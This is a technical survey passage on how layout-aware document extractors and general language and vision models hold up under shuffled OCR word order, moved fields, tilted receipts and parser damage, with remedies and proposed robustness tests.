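Random order lowers LayoutLM's score by 44.6 points and BROS's by only 4.7. Sorting the words row by row already causes most of BROS's drop, and random order lowers its score by only another half a point. The original order probably inflates all three models' scores somewhat, because FUNSD's annotators listed the words item by item. That would also explain part of LayoutLM's 23-point drop with row-by-row sorting, which is roughly the order many OCR engines return.

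The paper describes permuting the whole benchmarks, without separating training pages from test pages, so the models were probably fine-tuned on permuted text too. If so, the drops measure how well each model can learn the task without a usable order. They do not measure how a finished extractor would react to a new OCR engine, where the drop could be larger.

The amount of training data matters here as well. SciTSR has 12,000 training tables, and the task is to link neighbouring table cells. Permutation lowered LayoutLM's score on it only from 99.05 to 97.32, while BERT, which does not use boxes, fell from 86.76 to 1.75.

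BROS is less robust on receipts with long values. Permutation lowered its score from 95.70 to 82.85 on a version of SROIE, but only from 96.73 to 95.86 on CORD. Addresses may be the reason, since the decoder has to find every link in a long chain of words. On the permuted SROIE receipts, the larger LayoutLMv2 scored 84.92 and the larger BROS scored 85.14, so relative encoding is not the only way to reach that level.

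The large LayoutLM is unsuitable for this comparison. With the linking decoder, it scored only 48.30 on FUNSD in the original order, with a standard deviation of 12.51 over five seeds, although it scored 79.27 with BIO tags. Its fall to 33.11 in random order is therefore weak evidence about the effect of word order.

It is also unclear how much of BROS's robustness comes from the encoding. BROS has a second new component, a pre-training task that hides all the text in a randomly chosen area of the page. When Hong and colleagues replaced only the position encoding in their own version of LayoutLM, scores rose by an average of 3.6 points over six tasks, and the score for linking questions to answers on FUNSD rose from 44.0 to 59.9. But they tested this only with text in its normal order.

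BROS took 0.072 seconds per page on a T4 graphics card, compared with 0.041 for LayoutLM and 0.144 for LayoutLMv2. The larger burden is pre-training on about 11 million pages, which a team cannot avoid by switching a finished LayoutLM to the new encoding.

The continuous encoding that Wang and colleagues tested on invoices has a similar purpose but keeps absolute coordinates. It also helps on receipts. When they trained and tested on SROIE without the 1D positions, F1 fell from 93.4 to 77.1 with lookup tables and from 93.9 to 90.0 with the continuous encoding.

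### Restarting the word count in each segment

*LayoutMask* uses local 1D positions, which restart at 1 in every segment. On the toy invoice, "Invoice" and "No." get positions 1 and 2, and "4711" gets position 1. These positions stay the same even if the OCR engine returns "4711" before "Invoice No.", so the model has to infer the order of the segments from their boxes and text. To encourage this, pre-training hides the first and last words of each segment three times as often as the others, since predicting them often requires text from a neighbouring segment.

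The paper measures the problem with global positions. It trains a global-position version of the model normally, then swaps the segments within some lines of the SROIE test receipts:

| Chance that a line is swapped | Address | Company | Date | Total | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.54 | 95.84 | 99.69 | 92.73 | 96.20 |
| 10% | 91.73 | 95.22 | 99.65 | 91.87 | 94.62 |
| 20% | 90.03 | 94.93 | 99.60 | 91.67 | 94.06 |
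| 30% | 88.12 | 94.88 | 99.55 | 91.19 | 93.44 |

The address field loses 8.4 points, and the other fields lose little. FUNSD and CORD show no significant change, and the paper suggests this is because each of their items lies within one segment.

The paper calls local positions "naturally immune" to such swaps but does not run the same test on the local-position version. The argument is sound for the transformer, which receives the same vectors whichever segment comes first, but it does not cover the decoder. If the two halves of an address line arrive in the wrong order, a BIO decoder will still join them in the wrong order. The paper attributes the address result to the changed order of words within the value, which local positions would not fix.

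The decoder is probably only part of the explanation. At the 30% setting, the address score has an uncertainty of ±4.59 over ten runs, compared with ±0.51 without swaps. Wrongly joined words should lower the score by about the same amount in every run, so some of the trained models seem to have depended on the global numbering more than others.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement, although they tested reading-order prediction rather than field extraction. Their predictor, built on LayoutMask and trained only on pages in normal order, reached a BLEU score of 98.16 on ordered test pages and 98.12 on shuffled ones. LayoutReader, trained the same way, fell from 98.19 to 17.83.

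LayoutMask's extraction results also favour local positions, but less clearly. On FUNSD-r, which keeps real OCR order, it scored 78.2 with local positions, 66.2 with global ones and 67.8 with no 1D positions. Since LayoutMask was pre-trained only with local positions, much of this gap may come from the sudden change of input.

The drawback of local positions is that they make the extractor depend more on segments. If the OCR engine groups words badly, the numbering restarts in the wrong places. LayoutMask lost 19 points on FUNSD when OCR segments replaced the annotators' own. A team should therefore check how well its OCR engine groups words before it adopts this design.

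### Linking words directly

Several decoders avoid the limits of BIO tags by predicting which words belong together, wherever they are in the sequence.

Hwang, Yim and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial Dependency Parsing for Semi-Structured Document Information Extraction*, introduced SPADE, which treats the words and the field names as points in a graph and draws arrows between them. It builds the output in three stages:

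1. *Seeding.* An arrow from a field name marks the first word of a value, for example from "company" to "Acme".
2. *Serialisation.* An arrow from each word leads to the next word of the same value, here from "Acme" to "Ltd". The chain ends when no further arrow is likely enough.
3. *Grouping.* Arrows of a second type connect values that belong together, such as the name, quantity and price of one item on a receipt.

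If two words both point to "Ltd", SPADE keeps the more probable arrow and tries a different successor for the other word. The original SPADE also has no 1D positions. Its transformer uses only the relative coordinates, distance and angle between words, so shuffling the input cannot change its output. On eight datasets of receipts, invoices, forms and name cards, it matched or outperformed BERT with BIO tags.

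Hong and colleagues attached a simplified SPADE decoder to existing models. For each word, the decoder chooses the most likely successor from all the words on the page, or "no successor". With the text in normal order, switching from BIO tags to this decoder lowered BROS's score from 83.05 to 81.61 on FUNSD but raised it from 96.50 to 96.73 on CORD. LayoutLMv2's score fell more on FUNSD, from 81.89 to 78.16. Hong and colleagues did not test BIO tags on the permuted pages, so their results don't show how much the decoder alone protects against changes in word order.

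Token Path Prediction, the word-pair classifier of Zhang and colleagues, makes a separate set of yes-or-no predictions for each field. A page of 300 words requires 90,000 predictions per field, of which at most 300 should be yes. The training loss therefore has to keep the model from predicting no for every pair. At test time, the decoder keeps the best successor for each word and follows the links to assemble the values.

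LayoutMask benefited much as LayoutLMv3 did. It gained 7.5 points on CORD-r, from 81.8 to 89.3, but only 1.1 on FUNSD-r.

A decoder that does not need the reading order can still take its input from a transformer that uses it. When Zhang and colleagues removed LayoutLMv3's 1D positions, F1 fell from 80.4 to 74.2 on FUNSD-r and from 91.9 to 89.9 on CORD-r. Their full method also adds the 1D position vectors a second time, just before predicting the links. They did not test extraction on shuffled pages, so we cannot assume that the whole extractor is insensitive to order.

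On FUNSD-r, training took about two and a half times as long as with ordinary tags and used about 50% more memory. The method also makes errors. In one example, it found the boundaries of "SEPT 21" and "NOV 9" correctly but mislabeled both. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to relying too much on layout and too little on the text.

In *Document Information Extraction via Global Tagging*, He, Wang and colleagues use a simpler relation. Their model marks every pair of words that belong to the same item, then merges overlapping pairs into groups. They compared it with BIO tags on FUNSD and on similar forms in seven other languages. For the alternative reading order, they sorted the words from top to bottom and left to right, as a simple OCR engine would.

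| Dataset | BIO tags, correct order | BIO tags, OCR-style order | Pair tags, correct order | Pair tags, OCR-style order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUNSD (English) | 80.1 | 57.4 | 80.8 | 74.1 |
| Chinese forms | 89.4 | 39.7 | 88.2 | 84.4 |
| Average of eight languages | 80.0 | 59.6 | 81.1 | 76.2 |

The comparison probably favours the pair tags, because the model that uses them seems to have been retrained on the OCR-style order, while the BIO model was trained only on correctly ordered text. In three languages, the pair-tag model scores higher at linking questions to answers with the OCR-style order than with the correct one, which would be odd if it had never been trained on that order.

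The scoring is also too lenient for most companies. An item counts as correct if it has the right label and contains the right words in any order. Pair tags link "Ltd" and "Acme" but don't record which comes first, so the program still has to sort them by their boxes. SPADE and Token Path Prediction also predict the word order.

All of these decoders still depend on reading order when long inputs are split. He and colleagues cut inputs longer than 512 tokens into pieces, as many extractors do. The reading order then determines which words end up in the same piece, and no decoder can link two words that the model never processes together.

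### Correcting the order before extraction

A team can leave the extractor unchanged and add a step that sorts the words into reading order first. The traditional method is XY-cut, which repeatedly divides the page along blank horizontal or vertical strips. LayoutReader is a learned alternative.

A better ordering score does not guarantee better extraction. LayoutReader lowered LayoutLMv3's F1 on CORD-r by 12 points, and Zhang and colleagues give two likely reasons. BLEU measures correct runs of up to four words, but a BIO decoder needs all the words of a long address to be in order. LayoutReader also writes out the page one word at a time, so it can repeat or omit words.

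Their own order predictor avoids the second problem. It applies Token Path Prediction to the whole page and searches for a single path through all the words. Used as a first step before BIO tagging, it had these effects:

| Dataset | Unbroken values, before and after | LayoutLMv3 F1, before and after | LayoutMask F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUNSD-r | 95.7% / 97.3% | 78.8 / 79.7 | 77.1 / 80.7 |
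| CORD-r | 92.1% / 92.4% | 82.7 / 83.2 | 81.8 / 81.9 |

Reordering the words helped LayoutMask more than linking them directly on FUNSD-r (80.7 against 78.2), but it barely helped on CORD-r. The predictor also needs training pages with the right reading convention. The usual training set for this task has pages read down the columns, but receipts have to be read across the rows, so Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version on CORD.

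More recent methods order difficult pages better. *Reading Order Inference for Complex Document Layouts* (2026) needs no training on ordered pages. It uses language models to score how plausibly one OCR line continues another, then links lines in an order designed to keep a line's only sensible successor from being linked to a different line. On 140 multi-column pages it was 88.0% accurate, compared with 75.3% for XY-cut and 24.6% for LayoutReader, although XY-cut did better on regular layouts such as newspapers. *FocalOrder* gives more weight in training to the parts of a page where the model has made the most errors. On English pages, its edit distance from the correct order was 0.038 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.040 for the next best system.

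Neither result includes field extraction. *RT-DocLayout* (2026) points out that a separate ordering step can also pass its mistakes on to every later step.

Xie, He and Song (2026), in *ROAP*, use the predicted order as a hint and leave the input sequence alone. They first straighten the page and then apply a version of XY-cut that adapts to the size of the text. A strip counts as a gap if it is nearly empty and at least this wide:

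minimum gap = α × median box size + β × spread of box sizes

When the program separates rows, it uses the height of the boxes as their size. The choice of α can decide whether keys stay with their values. On the toy invoice, the median height is 25 units, the spread is zero, and the "Tax" and "Total" lines are 35 units apart. With α = 1, the program separates the two lines and reads each one across. With α = 2, it needs a gap of 50 units, so it keeps the lines together, finds the wide vertical gap between the columns, and returns "Tax Total 7.00 107.00".

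The program gives each word a rank *r* in the resulting order. ROAP then adds a learned bonus or penalty to the attention score of each pair of words, depending on the difference rᵢ − rⱼ. A second component adjusts the attention between words so that the image patches, which LayoutLMv3 and GeoLayoutLM also receive, do not draw too much attention away from the text. Xie and colleagues tested the two components separately:

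| Version | LayoutLMv3, FUNSD | LayoutLMv3, CORD | GeoLayoutLM, FUNSD | GeoLayoutLM, CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.20 | 96.73 | 92.01 | 96.34 |
| Reading order only | 91.08 | 97.82 | 92.31 | 96.64 |
| Text attention only | 90.84 | 97.89 | 92.14 | 96.57 |
| Both | 91.50 | 97.99 | 92.96 | 97.05 |

The text component contains no reading-order information, yet it helps about as much as the reading-order component. For LiLT, which takes no image input, the full method adds only 0.04 points on FUNSD and 0.10 on CORD. Xie and colleagues expected this because LiLT has no image patches to compete with the text. But if models were short of reading-order information, the reading-order component should have helped LiLT too.

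ROAP improves the two models that use images by 0.7 to 1.3 points, but the test sets contain only 50 forms and 100 receipts, and the results are reported without error bars. More importantly, both datasets already come with a hand-corrected reading order. ROAP might be more useful on poor OCR output, where there is more to correct, but Xie and colleagues did not test it on shuffled or wrongly ordered text.

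### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the text within some of the training pages so that the model cannot rely on its order. This works very well for predicting reading order. Shuffling half the training pages was enough for LayoutReader to reach a BLEU score of 97.7 on shuffled pages, and its score on normal pages fell by only 0.3 points.

The results for field extraction are less encouraging. Xue and colleagues recovered only about a fifth of LayoutLM's loss by retraining it on random reading order, with 158 invoices. Wang and colleagues found that shuffling all the text blocks in FUNSD during training lowered F1 on normal pages from 78.0 to 71.0 with lookup tables and from 82.0 to 78.2 with the continuous encoding. Swapping only neighbouring blocks did not lower F1 with lookup tables and lowered it by 1 point with the continuous encoding. They did not test on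 shuffled pages, so their results don't show how much this training helps there.

Swapping neighbouring blocks therefore looks like the safer choice for a small training set, and it is also closer to real OCR errors. Wang and colleagues note that, as a side effect, the shuffling may show the model where blocks begin and end, because it keeps each block together.

Two other models vary the order in training. *A Bounding Box is Worth One Token* (2024) introduces LayTextLLM, a language model that receives each box as a single vector next to its text and is trained partly on shuffled text. The paper reports a 15.2% improvement in extraction over earlier language models that use OCR, but this figure is for the whole design. XYLayoutLM uses a randomised XY-cut to produce several reasonable orders for the same page during training. It scored 83.35 on FUNSD, compared with 82.76 for LayoutLMv2. That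 test used the normal order, so it doesn't show whether the model performs better when the order is wrong.

Training can also include box and OCR errors. To train SPADE, Hwang and colleagues rotated the word coordinates by up to 10 degrees, warped them slightly, and occasionally deleted or inserted a token. They did the same for the BERT models they compared it with, so the comparison does not show whether these changes helped. GeoLayoutLM provides better evidence, because its noisy pre-training probably explains why it tolerated distorted boxes so well. *LayoutMask* separates random words from their segments during pre-training, which might help with badly drawn segments, but its large drop in performance with OCR segments suggests that this is not enough.

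To make an extractor less dependent on familiar values and fixed positions, a team could apply the more plausible value replacements and field swaps described earlier to copies of its training invoices. The extractor would then see invoice numbers in many formats and totals in several places. This remedy follows from the tests but has little direct support. The augmentation method that exchanges keys on pay stubs raised scores on normal documents, but that does not establish that scores would drop less when values or layouts change.

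An extractor trained this way needs to be tested on a different kind of change from those used in training. If it was trained on randomly generated dates, it may learn only what the generator produces. Testing it on dates and numbers from vendors outside the training set, or on the output of a second OCR engine, would show whether the improvement carries over.

### Matching remedies to failures

"Measured" in this table means that a study tested the remedy on the failure itself or on something close to it.

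| Failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer is misled by a wrong word order | Relative box positions, as in BROS | Measured: random order on FUNSD cost BROS 4.7 points and LayoutLM 44.6, probably with permuted training pages |
| The order is unreliable, but there are thousands of training documents | Continuous coordinates without 1D positions | Measured: no loss on invoices after training on 24,175 of them |
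| The OCR engine swaps segments on a line | Positions that restart in each segment | Argued from the design for extraction; measured only for predicting reading order |
| A value's words arrive separated or out of order | A decoder that links words, such as SPADE or Token Path Prediction | Measured: a gain of 7.5 to 9 points on CORD-r and 1 to 2 on FUNSD-r |
| The OCR engine reads columns or tables in the wrong order | A reordering step before extraction | Mixed: gains of up to 3.6 points with one predictor, and a loss of 12 with another |
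| Boxes are slightly misplaced | Similar noise in training | Indirect: GeoLayoutLM lost at most 1 point, but no study compared it with a version trained without noise |
| The OCR engine groups words into the wrong segments | Word boxes instead of segment boxes | Measured: OCR output cost two word-box models 1.5 to 2.6 points on FUNSD and two segment-box models 9 to 19 |
| The extractor expects familiar values or fixed positions | Varied values and layouts in training | Recommended only |

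## Testing extractors built on large language and vision models

A general-purpose model can extract fields without training on invoices. The user gives it the page and asks for the values, usually as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. A large language model reads the page as text, and a vision-language model can also read it as an image. Unlike an extractor that only tags words, both write their answers freely, so they can return a value that appears nowhere on the page.

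### What the model receives

LayoutLM takes the words, their order and their boxes as separate inputs, but whoever writes a prompt must choose which of this information to include and how. Lamott and colleagues compared several ways of writing OCR output into a prompt for GPT-3.5 and the open model Solar. The table shows three of these ways, plus the page image, for the last line of the toy invoice.

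| Input | The total on the toy invoice | Changes that still apply | What replaces the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR text alone | Total 107.00 | Shuffles, deletions, typos, synonyms, distractors, new values, and moving pairs within the text | Different spaces and line breaks instead of box shifts |
| Text with boxes | left:80 top:760 right:160 bottom:785 text:'Total', and the same for "107.00" | All 14 | Nothing needed |
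| Text laid out with spaces | "Total" and "107.00" on one line with a wide gap | All except the shuffles | Box shifts large enough to move a word to another line |
| Page image | The printed line | None directly | A new image with words moved, erased or replaced, or the old one tilted or blurred |

A program that lays out text with spaces places the characters on a grid according to their boxes, so shuffling the list of words should not change the layout. Small shifts in the boxes can change it, however. Moving "Total" up 20 units and "107.00" down 20 would leave them 40 units apart vertically, which is probably enough to put them on different lines.

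Lamott and colleagues found that adding layout information improved results by up to 15% over plain text. They also wrote harder questions for SROIE, such as how many of a certain item the customer bought, because its four standard fields need little understanding of layout. These questions make a better shuffle test than the date, which a model can often recognise whatever order the words are in.

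The form of the input can affect accuracy more than most perturbations do. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compares eight models given either the page image or Markdown text produced from it by the conversion program Docling. On scanned invoices, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 92.7% of the fields correctly from the image and 63.9% from the text. On clean synthetic invoices, all eight models scored between 84% and 86% from the text, regardless of size, so the conversion probably limited their accuracy. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, scored only 45.7% from the images of those same invoices. Results with one input form are therefore a poor guide to how the same model will perform with another.

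### Plain OCR text

Anvari's comparison of OCR engines uses five open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which received text without bounding boxes. The test documents were 47 FUNSD forms, 347 SROIE receipts and 100 CORD receipts. Key recall is the share of annotated keys that the model returns, and exact match is the share of pairs in which both key and value are right. The table gives both as percentages for Qwen2.5-7B with no examples in the prompt.

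| Source of the text | FUNSD, keys / exact match | SROIE, keys / exact match | CORD, keys / exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 63.3 / 50.4 | 99.5 / 68.7 | 90.5 / 87.4 |
| PaddleOCR | 57.0 / 24.8 | 99.4 / 57.4 | 69.3 / 48.6 |
| EasyOCR | 38.4 / 5.8 | 98.7 / 42.4 | 51.8 / 27.0 |
| Tesseract | 35.5 / 10.8 | 93.9 / 43.3 | 27.3 / 14.7 |

Using PaddleOCR's text halves exact match on FUNSD. On SROIE it lowers exact match by 11 points but hardly affects key recall. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. The SROIE prompt names the four fields, so the model does not have to read any keys from the page. On FUNSD the model has to copy each key from the page, and one misread letter in a key makes the whole pair wrong even if the value is right.

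Of the four models that found more FUNSD keys in PaddleOCR's text than in the annotated text, Gemma 7B gained the most, from 39.9% to 50.4%. Line breaks may explain the gains. Anvari put spaces between pieces of annotated text on the same row, but put a line break after every piece that PaddleOCR recognised, and a key on its own line may be easier to copy exactly. Giving the models the annotated text with the same line breaks would test this.

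The best model with OCR text differed from the best with annotated text in 10 of 27 comparisons (three datasets, three engines and three measures), but this count overstates how unstable the rankings are. Seven of the ten changes were on FUNSD, and the new leader was more than two points ahead of the old one in only two, both with PaddleOCR's text. On exact match alone, the leader changed in two of nine comparisons. Still, someone using the scores on annotated text to choose a model for forms read by PaddleOCR would have picked Qwen2.5-7B, although Mistral-7B scored 4.5 points higher on exact match with PaddleOCR's text.

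On the CORD receipt described earlier, where PaddleOCR put the first price before the first item, the four items cost 25.000, 28.000, 28.000 and 7.000, for a total of 88.000. After the shift, the total followed the last item. Qwen2.5-7B got only the second item's price right, presumably because the third item cost the same. PaddleOCR had read every amount correctly, so the error could not be found by checking individual characters, but it could be found by adding up the prices, which come to 151.000 in the shifted order.

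For most documents, order errors cannot be separated from misread characters, because OCR output changes both the text order and the characters at once. The reported character error rates, such as PaddleOCR's 42% on FUNSD, do not separate them either, because the calculation compares whole sequences and so counts a correctly read line in the wrong place as errors.

A tester could separate the two causes by matching OCR words to annotated words by their boxes and building two mixed inputs:

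| | Annotated order | OCR order |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated words | Clean score | Effect of order alone |
| OCR words | Effect of misreading alone | Full OCR output |

If Qwen2.5-7B scored 60% on CORD with the annotated words in PaddleOCR's order, order alone would account for about 27 of the 39 points it lost. Words that PaddleOCR missed or split have no clean match and need to be counted separately.

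The prompt also affects the size of the drop. Without examples, LLaMA 3-8B had an exact match of 38.7% on annotated SROIE text and 34.4% on PaddleOCR's text, a drop of 4 points. With one worked example in the prompt, the scores were 71.3% and 59.9%, a drop of 11 points. The drop was larger because the model had more correct answers to lose, not because it had become meaningfully more fragile. Scores also depend on which examples the prompt includes. With five different sets of three FUNSD forms as examples, all of medium complexity, Qwen2.5-7B's scores for partly correct values ranged from 53.7 to 61.8. A tester should keep the same examples for the clean and altered pages and repeat the comparison with several sets.

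Electricity bills provide a natural but uncontrolled test of moved fields, because suppliers print similar content in different places. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small 2,400 synthetic bills in six templates, converted to Markdown. In the best set-up, the prompt contained examples from three templates and the test used the other three. F1 was 97.6 for Gemini and 96.1 for Mistral-small. Both models evidently handled templates that were not in the examples, although the study still found that the template was the main influence on difficulty. The templates also differ in which fields they contain and how many (from 51 to 75), so the results don't isolate the effect of position.

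### Tilted receipts and unfamiliar cheques

A model given a page image has to work out the reading order itself. The tests of tilted and distorted receipts described earlier, which Nakada and Tanaka published in November 2025, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. To find out why it matched amounts with the wrong keys, they asked it in a separate prompt to transcribe the whole page. It put each item, its quantity and its price on one row when the receipt was upright, but often scattered them over several rows when the receipt was tilted.

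The model still read shop names and dates almost perfectly, so the losses seem to come from matching keys or items with the wrong values. It did worst on the list of items at tilts of about 20 degrees counterclockwise and 70 degrees clockwise, especially when the receipt's lower edge was much longer than its upper edge.

The scoring probably exaggerates the damage to item lists. Nakada and Tanaka matched returned items to true ones by position, so one missing item can misalign every later comparison. They also ran the model at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers vary from run to run, and all 1,710 images came from ten receipts. The broad pattern is convincing, but small differences between neighbouring angles may be noise.

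A fine-tuned vision model can learn a shortcut just as LayoutLM can. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained open models on about 3,000 synthetic cheques. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached an F1 of 98.3 on new cheques of the same kind but only 59.3 on 400 Indian-style cheques. It returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400. Every training cheque was dated 2024, so the model had apparently learned to produce a typical date instead of reading the one on the cheque. SmolVLM2-2.2B, trained on the same data, fell only from 90.6 to 78.8. The Indian-style cheques differed from the training cheques in layout, bank and date format, so the overall drops could have several causes, but the shortcut almost certainly explains the repeated date.

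Models without fine-tuning had a different problem with dates. On 750 synthetic cheques, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones. Patel and colleagues say this happened because the model listed every string on the cheque that looked like a date. This resembles failing a distractor test, but nobody added the extra strings in a controlled way. The paper reports 99% recall for the model on dates, which is possible only if a wrong date does not count as a missed one. Separate counts of correct, wrong and blank answers would have made the result clearer.

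### Damage to the parser's output

Many systems use a document parser, which divides the page into blocks such as paragraphs and tables, extracts their text and passes it to a language model. In *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited two parsers, MinerU and PP-StructureV3, on 1,000 pages. They added 29 kinds of visible damage to each page and compared each parser's output before and after.

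They count a block as lost unless the new output has a block that overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.1 and has similar text. The similarity must be at least 0.5, where

similarity = length of the longest shared sequence of characters / length of the longer text

The shared characters must be in the same order but need not be adjacent. If the block "Total 107.00" becomes "Total", the two share 5 of 12 characters, so their similarity is 0.42 and the block is lost.

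Across the 29 kinds of damage, the share of lost blocks was a much better predictor of how much the recognised text changed than the damaged area was. For lost blocks, R-squared (the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains) was 0.727 with MinerU and 0.916 with PP-StructureV3. For damaged area, it was 0.384 and 0.110, respectively.

Some of this advantage is built into the measure, because a block whose text changes can count as lost. In PP-StructureV3, losses due to changed text had an R-squared of 0.900, but losses of the box itself had only 0.186. In MinerU, losses of the box alone had an R-squared of 0.927, so layout damage predicts text errors there even without the text comparison.

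A second experiment avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues damaged about 0.1% of each page in two ways, either by erasing a small area or by placing the same amount of damage where it would disturb the layout. A language model then answered 975 questions from the parser's output:

| Damage | Area | MinerU, exact match | PP-StructureV3, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63.5 | 63.6 |
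| Small erasure | 0.10% | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Small damage aimed at the layout | 0.11% | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Large erasure | 16.61% | 38.8 | 38.4 |

When the damaged area is the same size, its position clearly matters. For an invoice, a thin mark through the total row could be a more informative test than a large stain in the margin. In a test on 80 pages with PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a parser built on a vision-language model, damage aimed at the layout again caused more block loss, but the differences in the answers were too small to be conclusive.

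Block loss is less useful for judging a single field. If a parser changes "Total 107.00" to "Total 101.00", the similarity is 0.92 and the block counts as preserved. Also, most of the pages come from articles and reports, not invoices. A tester should therefore locate parser failures with block loss and score the extracted values separately.

### Current models on degraded pages

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which has the broadest results for recent models. It contains 1,475 generated pages, including invoices, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version, and a version with real-world degradation. The last group includes photographs of printed pages and of screens. All three versions have the same content, so the difference in scores measures the effect of image quality. Averaged over 58 models, the score fell by 3.3 points with digital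 degradation and 11.6 points with real-world degradation.

| Model | Clean | Really degraded | Drop in points | Reading order, average of all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR (parsing specialist) | 87.2 | 69.1 | 18.1 | 75.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 75.0 | 8.1 | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 75.3 | 7.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 75.7 | 4.2 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 61.6 | 12.6 | 53.7 |

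TeleOCR is the best model on clean pages but loses its lead on real photographs and captures. The general models lose less on average (9.3 points, against 14.2 for multi-stage specialists), although GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception. All four general models in the table score well below TeleOCR on reading order, which the main score does not include.

A high score on another benchmark does not guarantee a high score on PureDocBench. *WeVisDoc* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its parser scored 95.4 on OmniDocBench v1.6, a widely used collection of pages, but averaged 75.5 on PureDocBench. A second round of training aimed at the parser's remaining errors raised its score on pages with real degradation by 4 points. That round combined several changes, so the gain cannot be credited to any one of them.

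PureDocBench scores the text, formulas and tables of a whole page rather than selected fields, so a parsing error that barely changes the score can still make an extracted value wrong. On one clean bill of lading, GLM-OCR misread one digit of the total, changing USD 426,370.00 to 420,370.00, but got the amount in words right. On a digitally degraded page, Gemini 3.1 Pro read growth of +11% as 112%, although it read the other two versions of the page correctly. Conversely, a parser could lose many points on formulas without affecting extraction from invoices.

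No published study appears to have tested extraction by current frontier models by shuffling OCR text or moving fields in a controlled way. The closest results concern older models or other tasks. In *Analyzing the Efficacy of an LLM-Only Approach for Image-based Document Question Answering*, Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2023) shuffled OCR text for Flan-T5, an earlier language model, and found that performance fell most on questions about infographics. GPT-4.1 mini lost a few points when its text and boxes changed together.

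*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled written solutions to mathematics problems and had a GPT-OSS model extract the answers. Accuracy was 91.3% with the original text, 90.9% with the lines shuffled and 62.2% with the words shuffled. The result may not carry over to invoices, but it is a reason to test line shuffling and word shuffling separately.

LayoutLM's drops don't show how much a general model's performance would fall. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned LayoutLM on 158 invoices, from which it could learn that a field usually has a particular position or form. A general model is trained on far more text and may need no invoice examples, so it could depend less on these cues. It could also have weaknesses that LayoutLM lacks, such as inventing a plausible value. Finding out which effect is larger requires testing the general model itself.

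### Adapting the tests

For models that read text, the tester can save the words and boxes from one OCR run and build every prompt from that list. Useful prompt variants include shuffled lines, shuffled words within each line, and text read by columns. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for scoring parser output, lists realistic errors to add, such as reading straight across two columns, swapping the day and month of a date, and replacing the zeros in an identifier with the letter O.

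For models that read images, moving a field requires a new page. The best starting point is a document whose source is available, such as the HTML files from which PureDocBench's pages were made:

1. Render the original page, and a second version with the total and its key near the top. Use the same fonts and image size for both.
2. Give both versions the same tilt, blur or other damage, or none.
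3. Ask for the fields with the same prompt, several times if the answers vary.
4. In a separate prompt, ask for a transcription of the page. If "Total" and "107.00" are already on different lines there, the model has probably misread the layout. If the transcription is right but the field is wrong, the error more likely occurred in choosing the value.

If only a scan is available, the tester can cut out the key and value and paste them elsewhere. The edges of the patches might affect the model, so the control is a copy with the same pieces cut out and pasted back in place.

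A global shuffle has no exact equivalent for images. Printing the words in random places produces a different document, and even a person could not match its keys with their values. Tilted pages and tables with narrow gaps between rows are fairer tests of reading order because the right answer stays clear.

Rendering also works for replaced values. To test whether a model copies what is printed or "corrects" it, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) changes about 5% of the characters in a text, prints the result as a page, and uses the altered text as the correct answer. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) used similar pages in Ancient Greek and Arabic and found that changing characters within words affected transcription much more than changing the word order, which had little effect.

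*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-OCR, in its most compressed setting, read about 20% of the text correctly on pages of random letters, compared with about 90% on natural text. Random values may therefore test character recognition as much as field extraction, which is another reason to take replacement invoice numbers from real invoices. The transcription shows whether the model could read them. Berghaus and colleagues caution that public invoice collections may be in the models' training data, so new values also guard against memorised answers.

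Testers usually cannot retrain a commercial model to find out whether a drop in score comes from unfamiliar pages, but they can put a few altered pages with correct answers in the prompt. If the score recovers, the altered pages still contain enough information. If it does not, the cause remains unknown, because a few examples teach a model much less than retraining does. Testers should also separate wrong answers that were copied from elsewhere on the page from those that do not appear on it. Returning "7.00" as the total suggests that the model chose the wrong amount, while returning "114.00" suggests that it added the tax to a total that already included it.
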